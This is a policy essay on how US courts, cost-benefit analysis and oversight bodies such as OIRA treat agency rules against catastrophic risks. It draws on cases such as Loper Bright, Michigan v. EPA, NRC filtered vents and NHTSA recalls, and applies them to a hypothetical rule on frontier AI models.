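In June 2024, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, so judges now interpret unclear statutes for themselves. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, describes the resulting review as having two steps. The court first determines, without deferring to the agency, whether Congress gave it the power to act. If so, the court then examines the agency's reasoning and should accept any decision that is reasonable and reasonably explained. An agency with strong evidence of a dangerous risk can therefore lose at the first step, before the court considers that evidence.

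*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) found that in the first six months after that ruling, lower federal courts blocked, sent back or struck down new rules in 31 of 37 decisions, or 84%. By contrast, they fully upheld individual orders, such as permits and penalties, in 54 of 76 decisions. But Craig counted decisions and not rules, so a single disputed rule could appear several times, as one on gender identity in schools did. The count also includes temporary blocks, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without *Loper Bright*.

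Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper*. Judges accepted the agency's reading of the statute in 57% of them, compared with about 77% in an earlier study of cases under *Chevron*. They accepted it in 16 of the 18 cases where they concluded that Congress had meant to leave the agency some discretion, but in only 4 of the 19 where they found the wording clear. A few rules still failed for other reasons even though the court had accepted the agency's reading.

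Both studies cover only rules that somebody challenged, and both are mostly about statutory interpretation, so neither shows how many rules failed because the agency lacked numbers. Craig reports that courts treated the validity of new rules as a question of the agency's authority 18 times, compared with 5 times for orders. This suggests that courts are now more likely to strike down a new AI rule because the agency lacked authority to issue it than because the agency didn't estimate the probability of harm.

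In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, arguing mainly that the Clean Air Act does not give it the power to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change. States and health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. If judges accept the EPA's argument about its power, they will not need to decide whether the evidence of danger is good enough.

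Courts may also be getting stricter in reviewing agencies' reasoning. *The Brave New World of Administrative Law* (Wildermuth, 2026) cites *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) as one sign that the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies. In that case, the Court voted five to four to suspend limits on pollution that drifts across state borders. The EPA had ample figures but had not adequately explained whether they still held if many of the states dropped out of the plan.

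### A hypothetical rule on frontier models

Suppose a developer sues a US agency over a rule that requires developers to test how much each new frontier model can help people make biological weapons, and to report the results. If a model gives novices substantial help, the developer must withhold it until it has effective safeguards.

The court would first check whether the agency had the legal power to act. If the agency relied on an old statute about consumer products or trade, it would probably lose. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in 2022, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. Stopping the release of a leading AI model could well be such a decision.

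If Congress had clearly granted the power, the agency would still have to address the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which, unlike the computer-based tests, found no clear benefit to novices from AI. An agency that cited only the computer-based tests would be ignoring an important aspect of the problem. It could reply that the trial was small, that its models are out of date, and that a single successful attempt could kill a great many people. It should also explain why screening orders for synthetic DNA would not be enough on its own, because NHTSA lost in court for never discussing an obvious alternative. The agency could cite forecasters' estimates of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak, but presenting them as expert opinion would be safer than presenting them as a measured frequency.

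After that, much would depend on the statute. The forecasts in this table are rough judgments based on the cases above.

| Wording of the statute | What the agency would have to show | Testing and reporting | Withholding a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers pollution-style dangers that "may reasonably be anticipated" | A reasoned judgment about probability and severity together | Very likely to survive | Likely to survive if the agency answers the contrary evidence |
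| Requires a "significant risk", as Stevens read the benzene statute | That a significant risk is more likely than not | Likely to survive | Uncertain |
| Requires substantial evidence and the least burdensome rule, as the asbestos statute did | The costs and benefits of each milder option | Likely to survive, as one of the mildest options | Likely to fail |

A rule against loss of control would be harder to defend than one against biological weapons. The agency could point to the incidents that developers reported in 2026, and under the benzene opinion it could make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support. But other reputable scientists consider the scenario implausible, and the agency would have to explain why it disagreed with them. Under the first kind of statute, a court might well accept that explanation for a duty to test models and report incidents, but it would scrutinize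 a ban much more closely.

If the agency instead wrote no rule, hardly anyone could successfully sue it, and Livermore criticizes this imbalance. Congress could reduce it by setting a deadline for a specific rule, because a court could order the agency to issue the rule if it missed the deadline.

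## Does cost-benefit analysis leave catastrophic risks out?

A US rule on frontier models would normally have to pass OIRA review, with a cost-benefit analysis, before a company could challenge it in court. Agencies are not officially instructed to ignore catastrophes they cannot quantify. But they often do not quantify important benefits, and people disagree about what happens to a rule when they don't.

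### How agencies put a price on a rule

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires a rule's benefits to "justify" its costs. President Reagan's 1981 order required them to "outweigh" the costs. "Justify" is the softer word, and it allows agencies to consider benefits that nobody has priced.

Circular A-4 explains the method. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that includes OIRA, issued it in 2003 and revised it heavily in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version.

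An analyst starts by describing what would probably happen without the rule, then estimates what the rule and its main alternatives would change. According to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the EPA traditionally modelled how far a clean-air rule would reduce people's exposure to pollution, used health studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and put a dollar value on preventing them. For a rule on frontier models, an analyst could not complete the second step, because no study links a model's test results to a number of deaths.

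The dollar value of a prevented death is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives the example of people who would each pay $10 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000. Among 100,000 such people, the cut prevents one death on average, and together they would pay $1 million for it. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Actual US estimates are much higher and come mostly from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) put the usual figure at $10 million to $12 million as of 2022. The figure applies only to small changes in risk and does not measure what a particular person would pay to avoid certain death.

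Analysts also discount future effects, giving them less weight the later they occur. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3% and 7% a year, and the 2023 revision used 2%. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, preventing one 50 years from now is worth $4.8 million today at 2%, but only about $440,000 at 7%. High rates therefore lower the value of preventing distant catastrophes, whether or not anyone can measure them. They matter much less for a danger expected within ten years, since even 7% only halves the value over a decade.

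Britain and the EU rely less on a single total. The UK Treasury's Green Book has long used a discount rate of 3.5%, with a lower rate for health, and tells officials to weigh effects they cannot price alongside those they can. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) cites a study that found the European Commission had put a monetary value on at least some benefits in only 28% of its first seventy impact assessments.

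In its 2023 revision of the US circular, OMB told agencies not to exclude an effect "simply because its estimation is highly uncertain", and suggested that they calculate how much a rule would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe for its benefits to equal its costs. The economist Kenkel objected that the draft revision departed from standard analysis in several ways, including its treatment of effects without a monetary value. The restored 2003 version also recommends break-even calculations, but the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* calls that version's guidance on uncertain catastrophes vague.

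### Rules that agencies issued without numbers

*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) examines all 106 major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. A major rule is one that OMB expects to have an economic effect of more than $100 million.

| What the agency quantified | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and all benefits | 2 |
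| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

In 47 of the 106 rules, or 44%, the agency gave no figure for the benefits. Agencies claimed that a cost or benefit was impossible to quantify in principle for only nine rules, and for 77 they blamed missing data, modelling difficulties or similar problems.

Sinden studied 45 analyses that the EPA prepared for major rules between 2002 and 2015. She chose the EPA because other scholars usually treat its analyses as the best in government. In 80% of the analyses she studied, the agency lacked the data to quantify some benefits that it had described as at least potentially important, significant or substantial.

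These findings support the complaint that cost-benefit analysis misses much of what rules achieve. But agencies issued all of these rules, so a missing number evidently doesn't stop a rule by itself. Neither study covers rules that agencies abandoned before issuing them, and Masur and Posner report that the rules with no quantified benefits were either fairly cheap or required by statute. The 36 rules with figures only for costs had average costs of about $150 million, compared with about $750 million for the 48 with some figures for both costs and benefits. Agencies may simply put more effort into measuring benefits when more money is at stake. Even so, an expensive rule on frontier models that no statute required would have few precedents in this sample.

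The closest precedent for regulating a catastrophic risk is a 2010 rule on deepwater oil drilling, which the Interior Department issued after the BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The department knew of one catastrophic spill among 4,123 deepwater wells. It did not estimate how much the rule would reduce that risk, or what preventing a spill would be worth. Masur and Posner note that the spill had cost BP $42.2 billion by February 2013. At one spill per 4,123 wells, that comes to about $10 million per well, so precautions costing $1 million per well would pay for themselves if they prevented a tenth of such spills. The department could not have known the spill's full cost in 2010, but it could have made a rough version of this calculation.

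Masur and Posner suspect that agencies sometimes call benefits unquantifiable to avoid the embarrassment of publishing an analysis that their own rule fails. They think the missing estimates hide both rules that cost too much and rules that should have been stricter. They would let agencies guess, provided the agencies later check their guesses against what happened.

### Whether a missing number counts as zero

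If a reviewer counts benefits as zero whenever they lack a monetary value, a rule to prevent an unquantified catastrophe appears to have only costs. The economist Robert Hahn openly used this approach in a study of 136 rules. He assigned zero benefits to dozens of them because the agencies had not given the benefits a monetary value. These included requirements for double hulls on oil tankers and limits on toxic pollutants in drinking water.

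The legal scholar Richard Parker replied that these benefits were plainly greater than zero. One of his examples was a 1995 EPA rule on municipal waste incinerators. The rule reduced emissions of dioxin, cadmium, mercury and lead, all known to be dangerous, but the EPA had put a value only on the reductions in other pollutants.

Hahn argued that unpriced benefits should be counted as zero because this gives agencies a reason to produce better numbers, any other figure would be arbitrary, and officials can still consider those benefits separately. Masur and Posner answer that an incentive is useless when agencies can't get the information, and that an informed guess is less arbitrary than zero. They also argue that if officials may overrule the total by pointing to unpriced benefits, Hahn cannot call a rule a mistake just because it fails his test.

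Hahn's point about incentives has some force for harms like those of benzene and asbestos, where the agencies that lost in court could have produced better figures, but little for loss of control over AI, where no amount of effort would show how often it happens. Parker still expected agencies to explain themselves, and criticised the EPA for never saying whether emissions of these poisons were a serious risk, or how much of that risk came from incinerators.

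Official totals have a milder form of the same problem. In a draft report on regulation, OMB (2004) left six rules out of its totals of costs and benefits because their agencies had monetised neither.

*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) shows how an incomplete estimate of benefits can weaken the case for a rule. The EPA had limited power plants' emissions of mercury and other toxic substances at a cost of $9.6 billion a year, but it valued the mercury benefits at only about $5 million. Sinden explains that this figure covered only the IQ loss in children whose mothers, while pregnant, ate fish caught for recreation in US waters. It left out fish bought in shops, possible damage to the heart and immune system, all harm to wildlife, and every toxic substance other than mercury. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that no rational agency would make industry spend billions to gain "a few dollars" in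 benefits.

Masur and Posner overstate what happened when they say the missing values were fatal to the rule. The Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate power plants at all, and a lower court then kept the rule in force while the agency did so. The EPA had estimated that the same equipment would also reduce fine particles, with benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year, and the justices did not decide whether those benefits counted. Still, an official who read Scalia's opinion might reasonably conclude that publishing no number is safer than publishing a small, incomplete one.

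### Filtered vents after Fukushima

In a dispute at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials calculated a catastrophic risk and then argued that the calculation was not enough. In a severe reactor accident, operators may have to release steam and gas to stop the containment building from bursting, and the gas can carry radioactive material. A filter on the vent would trap most of that material. Sweden, France and several other European countries had installed such filters long before the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

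In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filters for 31 US reactors with containment designs like, or closely related to, those at Fukushima. They put the cost at roughly $15 million per reactor. Unless a change is needed for basic safety, the NRC may impose it on an existing plant only if it makes the plant substantially safer and the improvement justifies the cost. The staff multiplied the estimated probability of a severe accident by the harm that a filter would prevent, and found that the benefits were lower than the cost.

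They recommended the filters anyway, citing "qualitative factors". The main one was defence in depth, the practice of adding independent barriers in case engineers have misjudged how the existing ones might fail. Opponents in the industry and Congress objected that factors without numbers could justify almost any requirement.

In March 2013 the commissioners compromised by ordering vents that would keep working in a severe accident but leaving filtering to a possible later rule. They also told the staff to seek guidance on using qualitative factors. Further analysis found that even without filters, the risk of fatal cancer for people living near the plants was well below the agency's safety goal, and in 2015 the commissioners dropped the plan.

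This is good evidence that an agency can reject a precaution against a rare disaster because of a cost-benefit calculation. But the NRC had estimated the risk from detailed models of how reactors fail, rather than treating an unknown risk as zero, and most of the commissioners trusted those models more than the staff's general worry that they might be incomplete. The result also depended on how the NRC valued lives. It was still pricing radiation exposure at about $3 million per life, a figure set in the 1990s and far below what other agencies used by then, which made every safety measure look less worthwhile. Nobody has models of comparable quality for loss of control over AI, so an agency would have only the qualitative half of the staff's argument.

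### When an agency stops counting

Air pollution was the clearest example of a harm regulators could price. Resources for the Future reports that fewer deaths from ozone and fine particles have accounted for most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on those avoided deaths.

The EPA made the change in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" (EPA, 2026). It was especially doubtful about benefits in places where the air already meets national standards, and about the shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by an average value per ton. The agency said it would report only the tons until it had enough confidence in its models.

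The EPA continued to put a dollar value on costs. Its analysis estimates that stricter limits on some turbines will cost $19.4 million up to 2032, and that looser limits on others will save $53 million to $106 million, at a 3% discount rate. To get these figures, the agency had to assume how many efficient turbines companies would build. It also lacked cost data on the cheaper pollution controls that smaller turbines are likely to use, so it used the cost of a more expensive kind. Resources for the Future objects that the EPA did not treat uncertain costs with the same doubt as uncertain benefits.

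The missing benefits may have been small in this case. The 2024 proposal came with an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, but the final rule is much weaker. Utility Dive reports that the final rule will cut nitrogen oxide emissions by up to 296 tons a year by 2032, compared with 2,659 tons under the proposal. The EPA's yearly figures add up to something between a cut of 765 tons and an increase of 220 tons by 2032. The rule might therefore harm people's health slightly, and readers can't compare that harm with the savings.

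The EPA's criticism of average values has some merit, because a ton of pollution does more damage near a city than in a desert. But the usual way to handle an imprecise estimate is to give a range. Resources for the Future points out that the EPA had published ranges for decades, using methods that independent scientific panels repeatedly reviewed. The evidence is also strong. For the 2024 proposal, the EPA drew on two studies of long-term exposure, one covering 1.6 million adults and the other 68.5 million people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

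Issues in Science and Technology reports that the agency also left health benefits unquantified in a proposal on ethylene oxide, a carcinogen released by sterilisation plants, and in a new rule on municipal waste incinerators, the kind of plant Hahn and Parker had argued about. Outsiders can still do the calculation. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, in addition to climate damage.

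Whether a harm is measurable depends partly on what an agency chooses to measure. In the EPA's case, an administration that wanted less regulation stopped putting a value on a harm that the agency had been counting for decades. No auditor or judge had pushed the EPA towards a harm it could count. Agencies can also choose to measure more. In 2023 OMB encouraged them to describe what research would let them quantify a missing benefit, which might lead someone to do that research.

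### When the expected loss has no limit

Including a catastrophe in the calculation creates a different difficulty, which the economist Martin Weitzman described in a 2009 paper on climate change. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely. The $1 trillion loss adds $10 billion to the expected total, the $10 trillion loss adds $20 billion, the $100 trillion loss adds $40 billion, and the sum grows without limit. Economists say that this pattern has a fat tail. If each tenfold larger loss were twenty times less likely, the losses would add $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and the total would never exceed $20 billion.

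Weitzman argued that fat tails result from limited knowledge. Scientists have few observations of how the planet responds to a very large rise in greenhouse gases, so they have to allow for error in their estimates of both the most likely outcome and the range of possible outcomes. As a result, they assign extreme outcomes a much higher probability than a bell curve would.

Weitzman combined his fat-tailed curve for future consumption with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. Economists often take the value of a little more consumption to be C^(−η), where C is people's consumption and η is a positive number. This value grows without limit as C approaches zero. If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve, ruin is so rare that the average value stays finite. With Weitzman's curve, the average is infinite, which implies that people today should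 give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer. He called this result the dismal theorem.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem requires both a fat tail and the unrealistic assumption that the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero. People accept small risks of death in return for modest sums, so they do not treat survival as infinitely valuable. The theorem's logic would also justify unlimited spending to prevent asteroid strikes and every other conceivable cause of extinction. Robert Pindyck showed that once economists cap the possible loss, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

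Weitzman agreed that a ceiling was necessary, but replied that the result then depends heavily on where economists set it and that they have no data for choosing. He meant the theorem mainly as a warning against trusting analyses that leave out the extremes. The theorem gives a regulator little practical help, because even an infinite expected loss does not show how much a particular rule would reduce it, or which of two rules would reduce it more.

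### How small a reduction would be enough

Break-even analysis avoids part of this problem by asking how large a benefit would have to be instead of how large it is. Suppose a rule on frontier models costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill one million Americans. At $13 million per death, a little above OMB's range for 2022, the loss would be $13 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it reduces the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least

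cost of the rule ÷ (number of deaths × value per death) = $2 billion ÷ $13 trillion

which is about 1 in 6,500, or 0.015 percentage points. Spread over 340 million people, the rule costs each of them about $6 a year and lowers each person's yearly risk of death by about one in 2.2 million. The changes in individual risk are small, as the value of a statistical life requires.

| Yearly cost | Deaths in the catastrophe | Value per death | Yearly risk reduction needed |
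|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1 million | $13 million | 1 in 6,500 |
| $2 billion | 1 million | $7 million | 1 in 3,500 |
| $20 billion | 1 million | $13 million | 1 in 650 |
| $2 billion | 10,000 | $13 million | 1 in 65 |
| $2 billion | 20 million | $13 million | 1 in 130,000 |

Nobody knows how many people a catastrophe would kill, and that number affects the result of a cost-benefit analysis much more than the value assigned to a life, which economists argue about a great deal.

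The calculation does not show that the rule would achieve the reduction, or even that the original risk is that large. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If the chance is 0.3% and such an outbreak would kill a million Americans, the rule has to remove about 5% of the risk to justify its cost. If the chance is 1%, removing 1.5% of the risk is enough. If it is 0.005%, the rule's cost would exceed its benefits even if it removed the risk entirely. Also, some of the risk does not involve AI, and an attacker could use a model that the rule doesn't cover.

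The cost estimate may also be wrong. If the rule delayed medical research that would have saved 150 lives a year, its true cost would be nearly $4 billion, and the reduction in risk needed to justify it would double. A far-fetched danger like the strangelet can also pass the test if its death toll is high enough, so the agency still has to explain why the danger is real and how the rule would reduce it. The test is useful because an OIRA reviewer can ask whether a reduction of 1 in 6,500 is plausible without knowing the exact probability of disaster.

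The Center for Progressive Reform suggests that agencies unable to defend any probability should compare scenarios, and mentions several formal ways to do so. One, α-maxmin, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If the rule in the example above would prevent the catastrophe completely, the agency should adopt it when the weight on the worst outcome is more than 1 in 6,500. The weight plays the same role as a probability, so critics would ask why the agency chose it.

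### The case that ordinary analysis already favours prevention

Some economists and philosophers think standard cost-benefit analysis supports far more protection against catastrophe than governments provide. Shulman and Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* without giving any weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They calculate a combined risk of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war.

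They then consider a ten-year package of US measures, including vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

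The weak point is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim more vivid but adds no evidence for it. On their most cautious inputs, the package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so the conclusion fails if they have overestimated its effect by a factor of two. Ord's figure for AI is also far above the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, although that question covered a shorter period and a worse outcome.

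The package also combines very different measures. At most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to pandemic defences. Shulman and Thornley's argument is most convincing for the pandemic defences, because it draws on experience of a catastrophe that has already happened. One estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent only a fifth of them to achieve that reduction.

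The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person.

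In Jones's model, a society should keep increasing its spending on reducing the risk until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Under most of the assumptions he tries, this justifies spending at least 1% of national output a year, or about $300 billion, even if future generations count for nothing. If spending hardly affects the risk, the best amount can be zero. As with Shulman and Thornley's package, the result depends on how well the precautions work, which nobody has measured.

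Both arguments make it hard to blame cost-benefit analysis itself for the neglect of catastrophic risks, because an analyst who accepts even fairly low estimates of the danger will usually find that prevention is worth paying for. But they are mainly about public spending, which Congress can approve without an OIRA review. An agency that wants to make AI developers pay for prevention has to defend the same uncertain estimates to OIRA, and then possibly to a court.

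## Do audits, targets and the threat of review change what agencies work on?

Officials respond to overseers who can impose a serious penalty. A US car safety agency changed its methods after losing repeatedly in court, and English hospitals cut waiting times when their managers' jobs were at risk. Broader studies of US rulemaking have found much smaller effects. None of these studies sorts an agency's work into measurable and speculative harms, so they are a better test of whether oversight changes what agencies do than of whether it steers them toward measurable harms.

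### From design rules to recalls

In 1966 Congress set up the agency that became NHTSA, mainly to write safety standards for new cars. Some would force carmakers to develop technology against their wishes. The agency could also order recalls of defective cars, but few people expected much of that power. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing major standards and was putting most of its effort into recalls.

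Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, attribute much of the change to the courts. Between 1968 and 1978, judges decided ten lawsuits over NHTSA's rules, and the agency lost six. The losses included the cases over its two most ambitious standards, which covered antilock brakes and restraints that work without any action by the passenger, such as airbags. Judges wanted real-world proof that the technology was practicable, which was hard to supply because few cars had it yet.

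Judges were much more favorable to recalls. They accepted that a part was defective if more than a trivial number had failed, even if NHTSA could not say why and nobody had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to over 39 million in 1976–1980.

The standards were aimed at deaths in crashes, which were easy to count. The move to recalls was therefore not a shift from speculative to measurable harm, though it looks like one because the agency went from predicting what a new technology would do to counting parts that had already broken. The judges mostly doubted that the remedies would work and that the tests were objective. In a 2008 survey of 5,471 crashes, investigators traced only 2.4% to the condition of the vehicle, so NHTSA had moved away from most of the measurable harm and towards action that courts would uphold. Mashaw and Harfst see no solid evidence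 that the benefits of recalls come close to their costs, though they cite a statistical model in which a recall cuts accidents in the affected cars by about 10%.

A regulator that ordered AI developers to build an unproven safeguard into frontier models could face the same demand for real-world proof. Acting against a model that had already failed would be easier, but it would do little good if the first failure were a catastrophe.

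Congress and presidents, as well as judges, influenced NHTSA. After a court struck down most of the restraint standard, carmakers complied with what was left by fitting a device that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress passed a law that banned the device and strengthened the agency's recall powers. Later presidents appointed agency heads with little enthusiasm for new rules. Mashaw and Harfst call the near-standstill in rulemaking from about 1986 to 2002 "massively over-determined", so even on their account nobody can say how much of it the courts caused.

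Rulemaking recovered after Congress ordered new standards, mostly from 2000 on. But the new rules largely required equipment that carmakers were already installing, so the industry had little reason to sue. A low number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that agencies have stopped worrying about being sued.

### Counting rules across many agencies

Many legal scholars have treated NHTSA as an example of "ossification", the theory that courts, Congress and the White House have made rulemaking so laborious that agencies write fewer rules or give up on them. Yackee and Yackee tested this theory in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using the records of the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. They chose the department because its main agencies existed both before and after the mid-1970s, when review became stricter. They searched the government's official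 journal for every rule the department proposed between 1950 and 1990, found 2,792, and looked for the final rule that followed each one.

| | Up to 1975 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year of the proposal | About 90% | About 65% |

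The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. Rulemaking had clearly slowed, but only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more. Some of the extra time may have gone into better explanations, since the average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206.

Congress seems to have influenced the department's output more than reviewers did. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued over 170% more rules a year in the later period, largely because of the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Bureau of Indian Affairs proposed 28% fewer rules, and Yackee and Yackee suggest that Congress had lost interest in its work.

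An earlier study by Yackee and Yackee covered 14,495 rules from across the federal government. The law professor Cary Coglianese describes it in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). After allowing for other differences between rules, the study found that those subject to White House review were generally finished sooner. Review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken a long time for other reasons. Agencies may work harder on rules they know the White House will read.

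Agencies often recover from losing in court. Yackee and Yackee cite a study by William Jordan of 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In all but five cases, the agency eventually got at least part of what it wanted, often just by explaining itself better.

The legal scholar Richard Pierce was unpersuaded, arguing in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that people who know the agencies' work are the ones to ask whether rules take too long, and that a "veritable army" of them consider ossification a serious problem. Their experience deserves some weight, but experts are also more likely to remember a rule that got stuck for a decade than the hundreds that went through on time. Mashaw and Harfst object, more convincingly, that simple counts are a poor measure of what an agency achieves, since a standard requiring airbags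 and a minor change to a hunting regulation each count as one rule. Febrizio (2022) adds that rules may be getting larger, in which case a falling count could hide a growing amount of regulation.

The two sides may both be right, but about different rules. Yackee and Yackee accept that review may have blocked some important projects, such as OSHA's long attempt to regulate workplace ergonomics, and object only to treating those cases as typical. According to Mashaw and Harfst, Coglianese went further, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that empirical evidence does not support the story of a slowdown in car safety rules and a surge in recalls either.

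Yackee and Yackee's counts, like the OIRA withdrawal figures, leave out rules that officials never proposed. Acs and Cameron (2017), in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect*, came closer to testing for these. If the prospect of a hostile review deters officials, agencies under heavy scrutiny should produce fewer major rules. But presidents who want tougher reviews also tend to appoint agency heads who dislike regulation, and either could reduce rulemaking. To separate the two effects, Acs and Cameron used data from 1995 to 2010 to compare 18 ordinary agencies with seven independent commissions, whose members the president appoints but whose rules OIRA does not review.

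Under George W. Bush, OIRA scrutinised agencies such as the EPA and the Department of Education especially closely. Acs and Cameron found no sign that this reduced their output of major rules, or that agencies split large rules into smaller ones to escape review. Agencies did issue fewer of the less costly rules under Bush, but apparently because of the people he appointed.

This is the best evidence that fear of OIRA review does not stop agencies from writing major rules. It is weaker evidence of how review affects which rules they write, because the EPA's total would have been the same if it had replaced a rule on a poorly understood danger with one on a well-measured pollutant.

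### Hospitals under targets and the threat of dismissal

Targets have produced larger and faster changes than legal review. From 2001 the British government published a star rating for each public health care organisation in England, based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. Managers of organisations that did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results using official statistics, inspectors' reports and patient surveys.

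Reported waiting times fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings, which makes them a useful comparison. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, while 10%, 16% and 22% of those on waiting lists in the other three countries had.

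Ambulance services show how much the penalty mattered. Since 1996 they had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. The target then became a key part of their star ratings, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times from more than eight minutes to less than eight. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the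 improvement was real.

Work without a target sometimes suffered, as the multitask model predicts. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care.

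This is strong evidence that overseers can pull effort towards whatever they measure. But staff at the eye hospital could count the neglected harm, and did so by filling in an incident form for each patient. The government could have fixed the problem by adding a target for follow-up appointments. It could not set a similar target for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, so an agency under this kind of pressure might neglect that danger for much longer.

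But regulators rarely face such pressure. Auditors usually cannot dismiss anyone, and the ambulance services had largely missed their target for years before the target affected their ratings. Hospitals also provide the same service thousands of times a year, whereas an agency may write only a few major rules.

### What people do when they expect to explain themselves

Psychologists have tested the effect of accountability more directly, in experiments that tell some participants they will have to justify their decisions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People reason most carefully when they know in advance that they will face a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. If they learn of the audience only after making up their minds, they tend to look for ways to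 defend their decision.

What the audience will judge also matters. In one experiment, participants had put money into a product that was doing badly and had to decide whether to invest more. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision were less likely to keep investing than those who expected to be judged on the results. In related work, people judged on their reasoning also gave better-calibrated probabilities, so events they gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. Judging an agency on results is especially unhelpful when the harm is a rare catastrophe, because a year without one shows little about how well the agency is doing.

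In one of Tetlock's experiments, people explained their opinions on issues such as capital punishment to someone they believed to be liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Many who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated opinions to match, while those who did not know gave more complex answers that considered several sides.

Agencies usually know a good deal about what their overseers want. If these findings carry over, conformity will lead officials to work on measurable harms only when the overseers they most want to satisfy want them to.

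In another experiment in the review, one closer to regulation, participants decided whether to allow a drug that would help some patients and harm others. Those who had to justify their decision were more reluctant to change the status quo when the change would create victims. A regulator that reacted the same way would hesitate to restrict a widely used AI model, even if it thought the risk was serious, but might also hesitate to approve a new one.

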